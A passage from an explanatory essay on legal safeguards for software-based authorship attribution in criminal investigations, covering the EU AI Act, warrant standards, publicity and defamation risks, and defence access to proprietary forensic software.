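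The annex also covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts. This could matter in France, where an investigating judge may commission authorship analysis, as in the Grégory case.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, document how it works, state its accuracy and ensure that it keeps logs. The police must assign trained people to oversee the system and, because they are a public body, assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on the system can ask for an explanation of the part it played, though national law may restrict this right. Developers can avoid most of these duties if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people.

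These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in this annex. Systems that public authorities already use may have until August 2030.

The act also doesn't cover the methods that have caused most of the documented harm. Neither Donald Foster's reading of the Ramsey note nor the keyword search that led German police to Andrej Holm would have counted as artificial intelligence. Even when the act applies, it doesn't require a court to exclude results from a system that violates it.

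### Before any trial

Holm spent three weeks in custody but never stood trial, so rules on what evidence is admissible at trial could not have protected him. In the United States, Rule 1101 of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts search and arrest warrant applications and grand jury proceedings from nearly all the other rules. A judge could therefore read an expert's opinion naming Avery in a warrant application, even if the same judge would not let a jury hear it.

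A lower standard makes sense because police need to search before they have all the evidence, and a search may clear the suspect. Probable cause doesn't require a probability above 50 per cent, and the Supreme Court has refused to define it as a percentage. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Court upheld the arrest of one of three men in a car containing cocaine, although the police did not know whose cocaine it was.

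A match can fall well short of that standard. Avery, flagged in a pool of 1,000 employees, had a 9 per cent chance of being the author, and the people on the eight-name shortlist had an average chance of 10 per cent. Neither result should justify a search without independent evidence, such as the login record that narrowed the possible senders to ten.

The judge can do this arithmetic only if the application includes the numbers. An officer may write that "advanced linguistic analysis identified Avery as the author" and leave out how many people the program searched, who else it flagged and how often it is wrong. Judges could require those facts in every application. They could also ask whether the police already suspected Avery before the search, because a match should be weighed differently if it was the only reason for suspicion.

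Challenging a misleading warrant application afterwards is difficult. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant must show that an officer made a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the application would have failed without it. Many courts apply similar reasoning to omissions. But an officer who honestly misunderstood a similarity score may have been neither knowing nor reckless, and the court will often admit the evidence because the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

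Rules for facial recognition offer a better model. After Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, Detroit agreed in 2024 to stop making arrests based only on a facial recognition result, or on that result followed directly by a photo line-up. A witness viewing such a line-up may choose the suspect because of the same resemblance that misled the program. For authorship, the equivalent would be a ban on arrests based only on a computer search and an expert's comparison of the same texts. A 2024 Maryland law went further and requires independently obtained evidence before a facial recognition match can contribute to probable cause. A legislature could extend such laws to writing style with few changes.

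#### Publicity

Warrant rules don't apply to the press or to an expert who speaks to it. In 2018 a major news organisation asked Juola whether he would analyse an anonymous *New York Times* article by a senior official in the Trump administration. No court would have checked his analysis before publication. Ainsworth and Juola point out that naming someone could have ended that person's career, and that only a scientifically validated analysis would have been good enough.

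A person wrongly named can sue for defamation, as Steven Hatfill did, but his settlement came more than three years after the article he sued over. English law can protect suspects earlier. In *Bloomberg v ZXC* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that people under criminal investigation generally have a reasonable expectation of privacy until the police charge them. The First Amendment makes a similar rule unlikely in the United States. In France, the leaked report linked Jacqueline Jacob to Grégory's murder years before the Dijon court ruled that the time limit for the conspiracy accusation had expired. Police can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping attribution results confidential and restricting who receives the full report.

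### Access to the software

In court, the defence needs more than the expert's report. Prosecutors in the United States must disclose evidence that favours the defendant, and federal rules give the defence access to the results of scientific tests and the reasons for an expert's opinion. If Avery is charged, a ranking that put Blake above Avery should count as favourable evidence. But if the police never recorded the ranking, or a private company kept it, the prosecutor may not know it exists.

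Companies may also claim that their software is a trade secret. Courts have disagreed over whether defendants can see the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. A California appeals court refused access in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), while a New Jersey appeals court allowed it under a confidentiality order in *State v. Pickett* (2021). In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), another New Jersey panel ordered prosecutors to hand over information about a facial recognition search, including the system's error rates and the other possible matches. *Arteaga* is the closest guide for an author search because it applies disclosure to a program that generated a lead, not just to programs that produce trial evidence.

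To challenge a neural network's result, Avery's expert needs to run the same version with the same settings on the same texts. Source code alone would not help much, because the network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. The Rule 707 draft partly addresses this need by having courts consider whether the opposing side can use the system, for example through a research licence.

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. This contributed to the wrongful convictions of hundreds of people who ran post offices, in cases that relied on data from faulty accounting software called Horizon. In January 2025 the government asked for views on changing the presumption. It should carry little weight in an authorship case, because a program can work as designed and still match a suspect to an email somebody else wrote.

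The defence also needs access early, because most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not disclose all the material that could discredit their witnesses before a defendant agrees to plead guilty. If the police had to record every author search and give the defence the record when bringing charges, Avery's lawyer could examine the match before advising on a plea.
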